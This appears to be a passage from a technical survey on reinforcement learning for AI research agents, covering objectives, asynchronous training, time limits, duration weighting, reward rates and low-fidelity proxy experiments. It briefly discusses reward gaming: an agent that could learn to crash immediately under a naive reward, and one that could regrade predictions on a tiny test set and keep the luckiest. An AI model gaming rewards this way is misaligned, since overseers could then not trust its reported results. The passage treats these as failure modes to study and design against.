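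$$\text{max@}k = E\big[\max(R_1, \dots, R_k)\big]$$

This objective does not penalize a failed ambitious attempt as long as another attempt in the set does better. It was motivated by a problem much like the one above, where the best of a large number of samples had got worse after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use a smoother version, the entropic objective:

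$$J_\beta(\theta) = \log E\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

Its gradient weights each attempt by $e^{\beta R}$, divided by the average of that quantity. When β is close to zero, the objective behaves like the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. In the example above, at β = 2 an ambitious change gets on average 0.71 times the weight of a safe one, so training still discourages it. The ambitious change gets more weight than the safe one once β exceeds about 14.7, and at β = 20 it gets 2.75 times as much. A large β makes early training unstable, but a small one gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjust β automatically for each starting point.

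TTT-Discover combines training with search. It trains a model on a single problem, and it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else, because only the best solution counts. Each attempt starts from an earlier solution, with preference given to those that scored well, led to good solutions or have rarely been used as starting points.

A run consists of 50 updates with 512 attempts each and costs about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In a competition to write fast GPU code, the resulting program took 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The method also lowered the known bound on a combinatorics problem posed by Erdős in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. In a second GPU competition, however, its result was no better than the top human entries, and on one mathematical inequality it did worse than an earlier AI result.

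Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on the GPU task, keeping the number of attempts the same:

| Model's weights | Where attempts start | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---:|
| Trained with the entropic objective, β adjusted | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Trained with the entropic objective, β fixed at 2 | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| Trained for the average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
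| Fixed | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Trained with the entropic objective, β adjusted | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Trained for the average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| Fixed | From scratch | 5,352 |

These appear to be single runs, so the small differences may be luck, but the large ones are informative. Building on earlier solutions cut the runtime by more than half without any training. Training from scratch achieved almost nothing, whichever objective it used. Si and colleagues trained for the average reward and gave the model the same starting program every time, which is close to the set-up that saved 23 microseconds out of 5,352 here. Their disappointing result may therefore reflect that set-up more than reinforcement learning in general.

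More training doesn't always help either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied plain GRPO to single programming problems and found that performance peaked after one or two updates and then declined. It used no entropic objective and only 320 attempts in total, compared with TTT-Discover's 25,600.

The $500 covers generating text and updating the model, and it depends on each attempt costing little to score. *CURIO* (2026), another method for training on single problems, uses tasks that stop after 9 to 18 minutes on one or two ordinary processors. If each of TTT-Discover's 25,600 attempts needed a pre-training run like those in Si and colleagues' work, the experiments alone would cost about $250,000.

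Juneja and colleagues tried single-problem training on machine-learning experiments. A 4-billion-parameter model chose which earlier experiment to build on and what to try next, and a larger model wrote the code. The small model got a reward of 1 if the result was in the top 30% of results so far, so the reward became harder to earn as the search improved. Over 12 tasks, training raised its average score from 0.72 to 1.01, on a scale where 0 is the original program's score and 1 is the best human result. The trained model beat OpenAI's o3, a much larger model used without this training, on six of the 12 tasks.

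One task, predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, inflates the trained model's average. The model scored 99.8% on it, while the best human result in the comparison is 83%. The passenger lists are public, so leaked answers are a more likely explanation than good modelling. Without that task, training still raises the small model's average from about 0.52 to 0.77, but this no longer looks superhuman and is below o3's 0.85.

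### When training pays

Training makes the most sense when a developer has many problems to solve. Suppose a search costs $8,000 per problem, as on the pre-training task, and a trained model would need half as many experiments to make the same progress. Training then saves $4,000 per problem, so an $86,000 training run pays for itself after 22 problems. For two or three problems, searching is much cheaper. Shorter experiments make training cheaper, but they also reduce the savings on each problem.

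This calculation assumes that the training carries over to new tasks, and recent results suggest it can. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time, on tasks made from old Kaggle competitions. They tested it on 22 other competitions, with 12 hours and one GPU for each. Training raised the share of competitions in which it would have won a medal from 37.9% to 72.7%. That matched Kimi-K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and came close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.3%, although each large model was evaluated only once and a single medal changes the share by 4.5 percentage points. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang also found that a trained 3-billion-parameter model could beat a much larger prompted one.

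The gain should also persist when the software around the model changes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues warn that improvements from search often depend on the particular scaffold, the program that manages the model's prompts and tools. When Du and colleagues moved their trained model from their own scaffold to Claude Code, a general-purpose one, it still won medals in 69.7% of competitions, compared with 42.4% for the untrained version.

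A developer can also train the agent and then search with it. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains a model on the four operations that its search uses: drafting a program, improving it, debugging it and combining two programs. On the same 22 competitions, training raised the medal rate from 39.4% to 60.6% with the search procedure unchanged, and a better search procedure then raised it to 71.2%.

Reinforcement learning accounts for less of these gains than the headline figures suggest. In Du and colleagues' project, the medal rate had already risen from 37.9% to 62.1% through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate recorded examples. The examples were stronger models' attempts at machine-learning work, cut off where they began to get worse. Standard GRPO then lowered the rate to 56.1%, although that drop is close to the noise. Only a modified method, which rewards each experiment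 instead of waiting until the end of the episode, raised the rate, to 72.7%. Someone who has already run several searches can therefore start by fine-tuning on the successful ones, which requires no new experiments, and then check whether reinforcement learning adds enough to justify its cost.

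## Handling experiments that take different lengths of time

A developer who trains the agent also has to decide when to make each update. Within a batch, one program may finish in a second and another in an hour. The trainer can wait for the slow results, use them in a later update or drop them.

### Waiting for the slowest program

In synchronous training, the trainer starts a batch, waits for every reward, updates the policy and starts the next batch. Suppose a batch has 128 programs, each on its own processor, and 127 programs take one minute while the last takes an hour. The batch then takes an hour, and the processors are busy for 2.4% of that time on average.

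Some answers take much longer than the rest even when the model only writes text. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a talk by Garg and Li (2025) about training at their company, Applied Compute, describes sampling 32 answers to each of 40 arithmetic problems. About 99% of the answers were ready after 40 seconds, and the last 1% took another 80 seconds. In *ThunderSync*, Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents synchronously and found that the GPUs computing the updates were idle 49.5% of the time.

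Some of this idle time is avoidable without changing the update at all. GRPO appears to need every reward in a group before it can start, because each advantage depends on the group's mean. But most of the work lies in computing the gradient of each episode's log-probability, which doesn't depend on the other episodes. Kang and colleagues compute this gradient, H_i, as soon as episode i has its reward r_i, and keep two running sums:

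$$g = \frac{\sum_i r_i H_i \;-\; \mu \sum_i H_i}{m(\sigma + \epsilon)}$$

Here m is the group size, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant. When the last reward arrives, the trainer combines the two sums and gets the same update as if it had waited to begin. With this method, a 27-billion-parameter model reached 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, after 121 GPU-hours instead of 234. (The score counts a bug as fixed if one of three attempts fixes it.)

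A research agent would usually gain less from this method. The method computes gradients while episodes are still running, but the update still has to wait for the slowest episode. If the slowest experiment takes an hour and the gradients take five minutes, the method shortens the cycle from 65 minutes to 60 at best.

### Updating with an older policy's results

In asynchronous training, the trainer keeps updating the policy while experiments run. Policy lag is the number of updates between the policy version that wrote a program and the version trained on its result. If the trainer updates the policy every ten minutes, the result of a 100-minute experiment has a policy lag of ten.

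The policy-gradient formula assumes that the current policy chose the actions. To correct for the difference, trainers multiply each contribution by an importance ratio:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)}$$

This makes the update correct on average, but the ratio for a whole program is the product of its tokens' ratios and can become extreme. If the new policy gives each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probability, the ratio is about 21,000, and that episode dominates the batch's update. According to Garg and Li, allowing more lag leaves fewer GPUs idle, but the ratios vary more and training can diverge. Trainers therefore cap the ratio, the lag or both.

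*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that training can remain stable with moderate lag. One run on reasoning problems continued for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four, and a larger model trained at a lag of about eight. The method uses one episode per task, so a fast episode never waits for slower episodes of the same task. However, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing more lag slows early learning. With a budget of 128 GPU-hours, Kang and colleagues' lag-free method scored 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points higher than training with a lag of one update.

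These studies used mathematics, software and terminal tasks, where episodes are fairly short. If the model is updated every ten minutes, an 80-minute experiment has a lag of eight updates. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* separates the lag that builds up while an episode runs from the lag added while the finished episode waits in a queue. A trainer can shorten the queue, but for a research agent most of the lag probably comes from the experiment itself. Only shorter experiments or less frequent updates reduce that lag.

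The simplest way to limit lag is to discard old results, but this discards the longest episodes. *DORA* (2026), a system for training on long chains of reasoning, treats these episodes as indispensable because they provide so much of the learning signal. In a compromise described in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer records which version of the policy generated each token, excludes tokens that are too old from the update, and trains on the rest of the episode.

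This compromise suits an agent that writes steadily throughout an episode, but it works badly for one that writes a training program, waits six hours for the result and then adds a short conclusion. The program is the oldest text in the episode, so the trainer would discard the decisions that produced the result and learn mainly from the conclusion.

The Solar Open 2 trainer also generates several batches' worth of episodes before its first update, so that slow episodes have time to finish. Otherwise, the first updates would use almost entirely fast episodes.

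### What a time limit removes

Some programs never finish, so every set-up needs a time limit. *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) stops most Kaggle programs after 600 seconds. A program that produces no valid predictions by then gets a reward of −10, while a valid submission usually scores between 0 and 1.

A penalty of this size can outweigh a large difference in quality. Suppose a fast program always scores 0.6, and a slow one scores 0.8 when it finishes. If a fraction p of the slow program's runs hit the limit, its average reward is

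$$0.8(1-p) - 10p$$

The slow program's expected reward falls below 0.6 once its chance of timing out, p, exceeds 1.9%. If a timeout earned zero instead of −10, the slow program would remain the better choice until a quarter of its runs timed out. The program also takes longer on a busy machine, so its reward depends partly on what else is running on the cluster.

The harm from a time limit is easy to miss because the log lists timed-out programs as failures alongside real bugs. As the agent learns to propose smaller models that finish in time, the share of valid submissions rises, which looks like progress. To check for this, researchers can let a sample of timed-out programs finish and compare their scores with those of programs that met the limit. Tian and Yang had to double the 600-second limit on four tasks because the datasets were so large that almost no honest attempt finished in time.

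If a program reports its results as it runs, they can still be used after a timeout. In Tian and Yang's second task, the agent proposes changes to a program that trains a small language model, with a time limit of 1,500 seconds. A run that reaches the limit counts as valid if it has printed a validation loss, and its reward depends on that loss.

### Programs that finish in under a second

Yang and colleagues saw what can happen when fast and slow programs compete. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 Kaggle tasks. They chose tasks on which the untrained model could already produce an occasional valid submission. Each PPO update used 128 programs, and each task took one to three days on eight A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours.

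On one task, predicting whether an online request for a free pizza would succeed, the average running time of the agent's programs fell sharply during ordinary training. The agent settled on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, took longer and scored 0.65. That difference is about the size of the standard error in the agent's final results on this task, so the example is better evidence that the agent drifted towards fast programs than that the drift did any harm.

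Yang and colleagues attribute the drift to the number of results that each kind of program returns. In a period of length T, they estimate the number of finished runs of program x as

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

where π(x) is the probability that the policy proposes x and Δt_x is its running time. Fast programs therefore contribute to more updates. To compensate, they multiply each program's contribution by its duration:

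$$\nabla J = E\big[\Delta t \cdot \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \cdot \hat{A}\big]$$

Here s is the prompt, a is the program and Â is the program's advantage. In practice, Δt is divided by the batch's average duration so that the updates don't become too large.

With duration weighting, the best programs scored 3.85% better on average than with ordinary PPO. In the run that Yang and colleagues plot, the agent found gradient boosting, a slower method that builds decision trees one after another, and scored 0.67 instead of 0.62. Running times still fell during training, which the researchers attribute to good programs also tending to be fast. Another of their changes, inserting print statements to give unfinished programs some credit, helped considerably more.

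### The comparison with larger models

To test their full method, Yang and colleagues compared the best of 128 programs from each trained model with the results of several large models using AIDE, the search system for Kaggle tasks. On average, the trained models did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024. Yang and colleagues count eight of the 12 tasks as wins, but in their published scores the trained model beat Claude on nine, including one where Claude produced no valid submission, and beat every large model on seven.

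| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained 3-billion model | Better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pizza requests | 0.627 | 0.663 | Higher |
| Essay grading | 0.794 | 0.746 | Higher |
| Matching patent phrases | 0.805 | 0.527 | Higher |
| Leaf species | 0.436 | 0.124 | Lower |
| Authors of horror stories | 0.701 | 0.404 | Lower |
| Predicting preferred chatbot answers | 2.211 | 1.081 | Lower |

The last three tasks account for more than half of the 22% average. They use log loss, which has no upper limit, so one program with overconfident predictions can greatly worsen a model's average over three runs.

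The way the winning program was chosen also favours the trained model. Its reward was the test score itself, and Yang and colleagues then took the best of its 128 final programs by test score, while AIDE had to choose a program without seeing the test labels. On the pizza task, the best of eight programs from the trained model scored 0.621, slightly below Claude's 0.627, and the trained model pulled ahead only with larger samples. The results show that a small model can improve a great deal with practice on one task, but they are weaker evidence that it would beat the larger model if both had to submit a single program.

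### Testing the explanation on two programs

We can test whether a surplus of fast results pushes training in the wrong direction with an example of two programs. Program x takes one minute and scores 0.6, while program y takes ten minutes and scores 0.8. If the policy proposes them equally often, the trainer receives ten results from x for every one from y, according to Yang and colleagues' formula.

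The table shows the average update to the log-odds of choosing y. Positive updates move the policy towards y, and negative updates move it towards x.

| Baseline | Equal numbers of results | Ten x for each y | Ten x for each y, weighted by duration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | +0.050 | −0.236 | +0.050 |
| Batch mean | +0.050 | +0.017 | +0.050 |

With no baseline, every result makes the program that produced it more likely, and the update favours x because x has ten times as many results. If the trainer subtracts the batch mean of 0.618, x gets an advantage of −0.018 and y gets +0.182. The update then favours y, but at only a third of its proper strength. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would bring it back to a little over half. Duration weighting restores the full strength in both rows.

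So a surplus of fast results slows learning when the baseline is accurate, but doesn't reverse its direction. The direction reverses when the baseline falls below 0.578, just 0.04 below the batch mean. A value function that is still learning to predict rewards could easily be wrong by that much.

Crashes can cause the same problem even if the trainer computes the mean perfectly. If each crash receives a reward of −10, a crash rate of 0.4% lowers the batch mean below 0.578. Both x and y then score above the mean, and x gets most of the reinforcement because it has more results. If each crash receives zero, the crash rate has to reach about 6.5% to have the same effect. Yang and colleagues gave failed programs a reward close to −10, so their training was very sensitive to any surplus of fast results.

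In a typical pool, each machine gets a program from the policy, runs it to the end and then gets another. Over a long period, such a pool finishes equal numbers of x and y, although it runs y for ten times as many hours. The ten-to-one ratio would be right if half the machines ran only x and the other half ran only y. In the typical pool, the results of y arrive later, but if the trainer uses them all, the only problem is policy lag.

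Discarding unfinished work leaves the trainer with a surplus of results from faster programs. Yang and colleagues' algorithm starts m × B programs and updates once B have finished. With m = 2 and equal numbers of x and y, almost all of the first B results come from x, which finishes sooner. If the trainer then drops the rest, duration weighting can't correct the surplus because there are hardly any results from y to weight more heavily.

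Time limits cause a different problem, which duration weighting makes worse. A program that hits the limit has the longest running time in the batch, so its penalty gets the greatest weight. Yang and colleagues mention that slow programs often time out, which may explain part of the drift they observed.

Before adding duration weights, a developer should check whether the programs the trainer learns from have the same distribution of running times as all the programs it starts. If they do, the weights can create a bias towards slow programs. If slow programs are missing from those it learns from, it is better to keep them running and use their results in a later update.

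### Charging the agent for time

Sometimes a preference for fast programs is exactly what the developer wants. Tian and Yang (Sherry Yang also led the duration-weighting work) train the agent to maximise reward per unit of time, which they call the reward rate:

$$\rho = \frac{E[r]}{E[\delta]}$$

where r is a program's reward and δ is its running time. By the quotient rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla \rho = \frac{\nabla E[r] - \rho\,\nabla E[\delta]}{E[\delta]}$$

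The denominator only changes the size of the update. The trainer can therefore use an ordinary method such as PPO and replace each reward with

$$\tilde{r} = r - \rho\,\delta$$

holding ρ fixed for that update. In effect, the agent pays for each minute at the rate it could otherwise have earned.

The best possible rate isn't known in advance, but a procedure that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967 finds it by repeated guessing. In the example with x and y, the procedure starts with a penalty of zero per minute, at which y is better because it scores 0.8. The rate of y is 0.08 per minute, so that becomes the new penalty. Now x is worth 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52 and y is worth 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so x is better. The rate of x is 0.6 per minute, and with that as the penalty, x is worth 0 and y is worth −5.2. The procedure stops at x because x is still better.

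An agent can write too many different programs to compare them all this way, so Tian and Yang estimate the rate from past runs. They fit a statistical model to accumulated rewards and times that gives recent results more weight. They simulate 1,000 batches from the model, compute the reward rate of each and use the 95th percentile. They choose a high percentile because the estimate should reflect the rate of the agent's best programs rather than its average ones.

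They also prove that, in a simplified setting, a good enough estimate gives a rate close to the best possible. This guarantee is very weak when running times vary widely. With times between 0.1 and 600 seconds, as in their Kaggle experiments, the lower limit it places on the rate is above zero only if the estimate is within about 0.02% of the right value. The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

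Failures need special treatment, or the agent could learn to crash on the first line. If a crash received zero reward and took no time, its adjusted reward would also be zero, which is higher than that of a working program whose reward per unit of time is below average. Tian and Yang prevent this by giving every failure a reward of −10 and treating it as if it had run for the full time limit.

### What the 19.2% and 85.7% measure

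Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B on 22 Kaggle tasks, with three runs per method on each. Their method did 19.2% better on average than ordinary reinforcement learning, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. They measured the average score that the agent reached within a fixed amount of running time while repeatedly revising its own programs. This measure suits a method designed to save time, and it is weak evidence of which agent would do better with no time limit. Sometimes the faster program was also more accurate. On the task of identifying horror-story authors, the reward-rate agent used logistic regression and reached a log loss of 0.469 in five seconds, while the ordinary agent trained 1,200 boosted trees for 13 seconds and reached 0.727.

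The 85.7% comes from the language-model task, which Tian and Yang call NanoGPT. Its target loss is 3.28, the same as in the pre-training contest that Si and colleagues adapted. The agent describes a change, and a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, writes the code. At the end of the time budget, the reward-rate agent's loss was 85.7% further below 3.28 than the ordinary agent's. For example, if the ordinary agent had reached 3.270, the reward-rate agent would have reached about 3.261. The difference in loss is therefore small, and the percentage doesn't mean that training was 85.7% faster.

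The NanoGPT comparison also changes more than one thing. The ordinary agent already had a reward for reaching the target quickly, so both agents had a reason to save time. Their bonuses for a lower loss also differed. Tian and Yang ran each method only twice, for ten updates of 64 proposals. Each proposal used eight A100s for up to 25 minutes, so one run could still use up to about 2,100 GPU-hours.

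### Score per attempt or score per hour

Duration weighting is meant to find the program with the highest average score per attempt, however long an attempt takes. In the example, that program is y. This is the right goal for someone who will submit one program and can wait ten minutes for it.

The reward rate is the right goal for someone with many separate problems and limited machine time. Suppose a company has 1,000 small datasets and one machine for a day. Program x can process all of them for a total score of 600, while program y can process only 144 for a total of about 115.

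Researchers often make many attempts at one problem and keep only the best result. Ten runs of x produce a total reward of 6.0 in the time y takes to earn 0.8, but they leave the researcher with a program that scores 0.6. It then makes more sense to reward improvement over the best result so far. If the researcher already has a program that scores 0.59, x adds 0.01 in one minute and y adds 0.21 in ten. The gain per minute is about twice as large for y, so even the reward-rate method would choose it.

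A developer who knows what a minute is worth can also set that value directly instead of estimating it. Choosing y over x gains 0.2 points but takes nine more minutes, so y is the better choice whenever a minute is worth less than about 0.022 points.

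## Making each experiment smaller

Shorter experiments ease most of the problems described so far, including cost, policy lag and time limits. A proxy run is a smaller or shorter experiment that stands in for the one whose result matters. Its fidelity is how closely it matches that experiment in model size, data or training time.

### What each cut does to the score

| What the developer cuts | What the score then measures | What looks better than it is |
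|---|---|---|
| Training data | Performance with little data | Simple methods and hand-made features |
| Model size | How well a recipe suits a small model | Settings that work only at that size |
| Training steps | Early progress | Recipes that start fast |
| Evaluation examples | The same as before, less precisely | Lucky recipes |
| Repeats with new random seeds | The same as before, less precisely | Lucky recipes |

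Using fewer evaluation examples or repeats mostly adds noise, which averages out over thousands of episodes. Cutting data, model size or training steps is riskier because it changes what the experiment measures. If short runs favour the wrong recipe, every extra episode pushes the policy further towards it. When each reward takes too much compute, it is therefore usually better to cut repeats first.

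Using a smaller model saves the most computing time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, list the computing time behind 2,653 experiments. Pre-training a model with 100 million parameters took about 18 H100-hours on average, and reinforcement learning on one with 7 billion took about 407. But other parts of the training setup matter too, since one set of pre-training runs with models of about 150 million parameters averaged 20 H100-hours and another averaged 117.

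A small evaluation set can mislead even a careful agent. In one experiment in *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself. It compared candidate versions of itself on six tasks, where fine-tuning raised its score from 0.58 to 0.75. On all 37 tasks, the version it chose scored 0.563, slightly below the original's 0.567. For pass-or-fail tasks with a 60% success rate, the standard error is 20 percentage points with six tasks, 8 with 37 and 2 with 500.

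If the trainer uses the same few examples throughout, the agent can also learn whatever happens to work on those examples, and the noise becomes a lasting bias. The trainer can avoid this by drawing a new random subset for each group, as long as all episodes in the group share that subset.

### Synthetic competitions with 50 to 200 examples

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues reduced the amount of data in each experiment. Their system, SandMLE, generates miniature tasks modelled on 60 Kaggle competitions, which average about four million examples each.

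Keeping only 150 examples from each competition would break the scoring. The test set is fixed, so an agent would still have to make predictions for all of it, and the published rankings don't apply to a smaller test set. The people on the leaderboard trained on the full data, so a program trained on 150 photographs would rank near the bottom however good its method was. A group of such programs would get similar rewards, leaving little for GRPO to compare. Downsampling also wouldn't create any new tasks.

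SandMLE instead builds each task from scratch, using a language model in four roles:

1. The data strategist reduces a competition to an abstract description, such as an image problem with 23 very unequal classes. It moves the problem to a new field, adds a difficulty such as blur, and invents a hidden rule that determines the labels.
2. The machine-learning developer writes a program that generates the data and labels them by the rule. The program also runs a few standard methods, whose results set the thresholds for a median score and for bronze, silver and gold medals.
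3. The operations engineer writes the grader.
4. The technical writer describes the task for the agent and leaves out the answers.

The animal competition from the first section became a task about road damage, with 147 artificial images. The images imitate short sequences filmed from a moving car, with more blur in each frame. The labels depend on measurable properties such as contrast and the share of pixels on an edge, so blur changes some labels from slight damage to "intact". Score thresholds replace the human leaderboard, and the agent earns part of the reward for each one it passes.

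Automatic checks discard tasks whose programs keep failing or whose thresholds are in the wrong order. Of 1,200 drafts, 912 passed, and Zhou and colleagues used 848 for training and 64 for validation. On a sample of 64 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 93% of its comparisons with other models and GPT-4o-mini won 26%, so the tasks separate strong models from weak ones.

Training consisted of 100 updates. If each update used 16 tasks with four episodes per task, and each episode ran 20 programs, cutting the average running time per program from 196 seconds to 14 would reduce the compute used for experiments from about 7,000 GPU-hours to about 510.

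The small test sets make the scores coarse. The instructions specify a test set about a fifth the size of the training set, which would leave about 25 of the road images for testing. Each image then changes accuracy by four percentage points. The agent can also grade its predictions several times per episode and keep the version that happens to score best on those 25 images.

### Results on real competitions

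Zhou and colleagues tested the trained models on MLE-bench-lite, a set of 22 real Kaggle competitions. The table shows the number of medals before and after training. For training, they used the ReAct scaffold, a simple loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result.

| Model | ReAct | AIDE | AIRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 → 5 | — | — |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 → 5 | 6 → 7 | 2 → 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 → 6 | 3 → 3 | 4 → 6 |

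With ReAct, the trained models also won 20.3% to 66.9% more medals than models fine-tuned on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the original 60 competitions. That means medals in one or two more of the 22 competitions. The trained models did better in most comparisons, which makes the result more convincing than any single comparison would.

The second benchmark, MLE-Dojo, has 62 tasks. Its HumanRank score is based on the share of human entries that the agent beats.

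| Model | Scaffold | Valid submissions | HumanRank |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | MLE-Agent | 27% → 40% | 9.6 → 12.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | MLE-Agent | 71% → 84% | 29.1 → 38.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIDE | 74% → 76% | 37.7 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIDE | 60% → 77% | 26.0 → 28.7 |

Much of this improvement may come from more programs finishing. Assuming invalid submissions score zero, the average score per valid submission rose only for the 30-billion-parameter model with MLE-Agent, from 41 to 46, and fell in the other three rows. The programs didn't necessarily get worse, since the newly valid submissions may be on harder tasks. But these results suggest that the miniature tasks taught the agent more about producing working programs than about producing better models.

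### What such small datasets cannot teach

An agent that only runs 14-second jobs has no reason to save checkpoints, estimate whether a job will finish in time, or stop a run because its loss curve looks bad. Zhou and colleagues limited each program to 90 seconds in training and allowed four hours in the final tests. When a trajectory exceeded the limit, they left it out of the update, so the agent learned nothing about long runs from it.

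Experiments on tiny datasets also reward methods that are wrong for large ones. With 120 road images, a simple classifier given measurements of edges and contrast can easily beat a large neural network trained from scratch, though the network would usually win with four million images. The hidden rules increase this bias, because an agent that guesses the right feature can recover much of the label from it.

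The tests on real competitions show that some of the training carries over to full-size data. However, Zhou and colleagues did not break the results down by dataset size or running time, and they did not train a comparison agent on larger tasks. When they raised the limit on turns, medal rates rose up to 30 turns and then fell, because the history no longer fitted in the model's context. This tests whether an agent can handle more steps, which is a different skill from managing a long-running experiment. Since programs generate the data, a developer could test the effect of dataset size by generating the same tasks with 150 and 15,000 examples.

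### Successive halving

A developer can also start many experiments at low fidelity and continue only the promising ones. In successive halving, every configuration gets the same small amount of training, the worst half drop out, and the rest get more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example that keeps the best third each time and triples the training:

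| Round | Configurations | Units of training each | Total units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 configurations to the end. If the survivors continue from saved checkpoints instead of restarting each round, the total falls to 297. For the 25-minute pre-training task of Si and colleagues, 405 units would cost about $49 and 6,561 about $800. But each run in the first round would last only 18 seconds, and the trainer may learn very little about a language model in that time.

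*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) explains when early elimination is safe. A band around each learning curve represents how far its current loss can be from its final loss. Two configurations can be told apart once both bands are narrower than the gap between their final losses. This takes longer if training converges slowly or the configurations are close in quality, and it is then better to train fewer configurations for longer.

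Nobody knows the right trade-off in advance, so Hyperband tries several. With the numbers above, it runs five tournaments. The most aggressive starts 81 configurations at one unit each, and the most cautious trains five configurations for the full 81 units with no elimination. Together they cover 143 configurations for about 1,900 units. Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular methods that choose configurations with a statistical model.

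### Why stopped runs make awkward rewards

Successive halving was designed to find one winner, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every episode, including those whose experiments stopped early. Suppose programs A and B reach accuracies of 0.52 and 0.51 after one unit of training. The trainer drops B and trains A for three units in total, which raises its accuracy to 0.61. If each program's last score is its reward, A's reward is 0.10 higher than B's, and 0.09 of that difference comes from the extra training.

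Rewarding each program for the round it reaches keeps the comparison fair, since all eliminations compare programs with equal training. The reward is coarse, though, because 54 of the 81 programs are eliminated in the first round and receive the same score. Computing GRPO's advantages separately in each round uses more of the information, but the weakest of the last three programs then gets a negative advantage in its final round, even though 78 others were eliminated before it.

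### Slow starters

Neither reward helps a program that starts badly and finishes well. A common example is a program that uses learning-rate warm-up, which begins training with small adjustments to the model and gradually makes them larger. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained language models with warm-ups of different lengths. At high learning rates, longer warm-ups often gave a higher loss at first and a lower one later, even when all the runs were stable. In the best runs, warm-up took up 23 to 39% of the 128,000 steps.

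Successive halving would probably eliminate such runs. Its first round would end after 1/81 of training, or about 1,580 steps. The best run with a 100-million-parameter model warmed up for 50,000 steps, so at that point it would have reached only 3% of its intended learning rate. It would finish warming up only in the fifth round, which only one configuration reaches. An agent trained on first-round scores would learn to propose short warm-ups.

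Stopping before the end of training causes a similar distortion, because most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a family of language models, evaluation scores rose sharply once this decay began, so a run stopped earlier looks worse than it is. Under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate at every step depends on the planned length of training. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that a run stopped halfway is therefore not equivalent to a finished run of half the length, and that comparing two optimisers too early can favour the wrong one.

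A developer can avoid this by keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up. When a score is needed, the trainer copies the model, quickly lowers the learning rate on the copy and evaluates the copy, while the main run continues unchanged. Topollai and Choromanska found that adding such a decay mostly preserved the ranking of the different warm-ups, so it corrects the distortion at the end of training but not the disadvantage of runs that start slowly.

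A model's score at the end of pre-training may not predict how it will rank after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained without learning rate decay scored below the best alternatives before fine-tuning and above them afterwards. If people will use the model only after fine-tuning, the proxy run should include a short version of it.

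For a narrow family of recipes, a formula can predict which run will have the lowest loss. Topollai and Choromanska fitted one to the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose warm-ups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, the chosen runs had losses 0.0016 above the best available, compared with 0.0126 for a fixed warm-up of 10%. A research agent can change any part of a program, so no single formula will cover all its proposals.

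### Learning from several fidelities

In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) train an agent to allow for such differences. Their environment returns stored results for four kinds of decision: a model's architecture, its pre-training settings, the settings of GRPO, and the mix of data for fine-tuning. In training, the agent sees the best configurations from low-fidelity experiments and can make up to five proposals for a medium-fidelity one. In the test, it sees medium-fidelity results and makes proposals for a high-fidelity experiment. For pre-training, medium-fidelity runs use 2 to 8 billion tokens and high-fidelity runs use at least 20 billion.

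The reward depends on every proposal in the episode:

$$R = -\frac{T\,y_{\text{best}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t}{T\,(y_{\text{best}} - y_{\text{worst}})}$$

Here T is the number of proposals, y_t is the score of proposal t, and y_best and y_worst are the best and worst scores possible. If scores range from 0.40 to 0.80 and the agent's three proposals score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the reward is −0.25, although the last proposal is the best possible. Repeated or invalid proposals earn −1. The agent therefore learns to guess well from the start, and any trial that scores badly lowers its reward, however informative the trial is. Developers can compute this reward only if they already know the best and worst scores.

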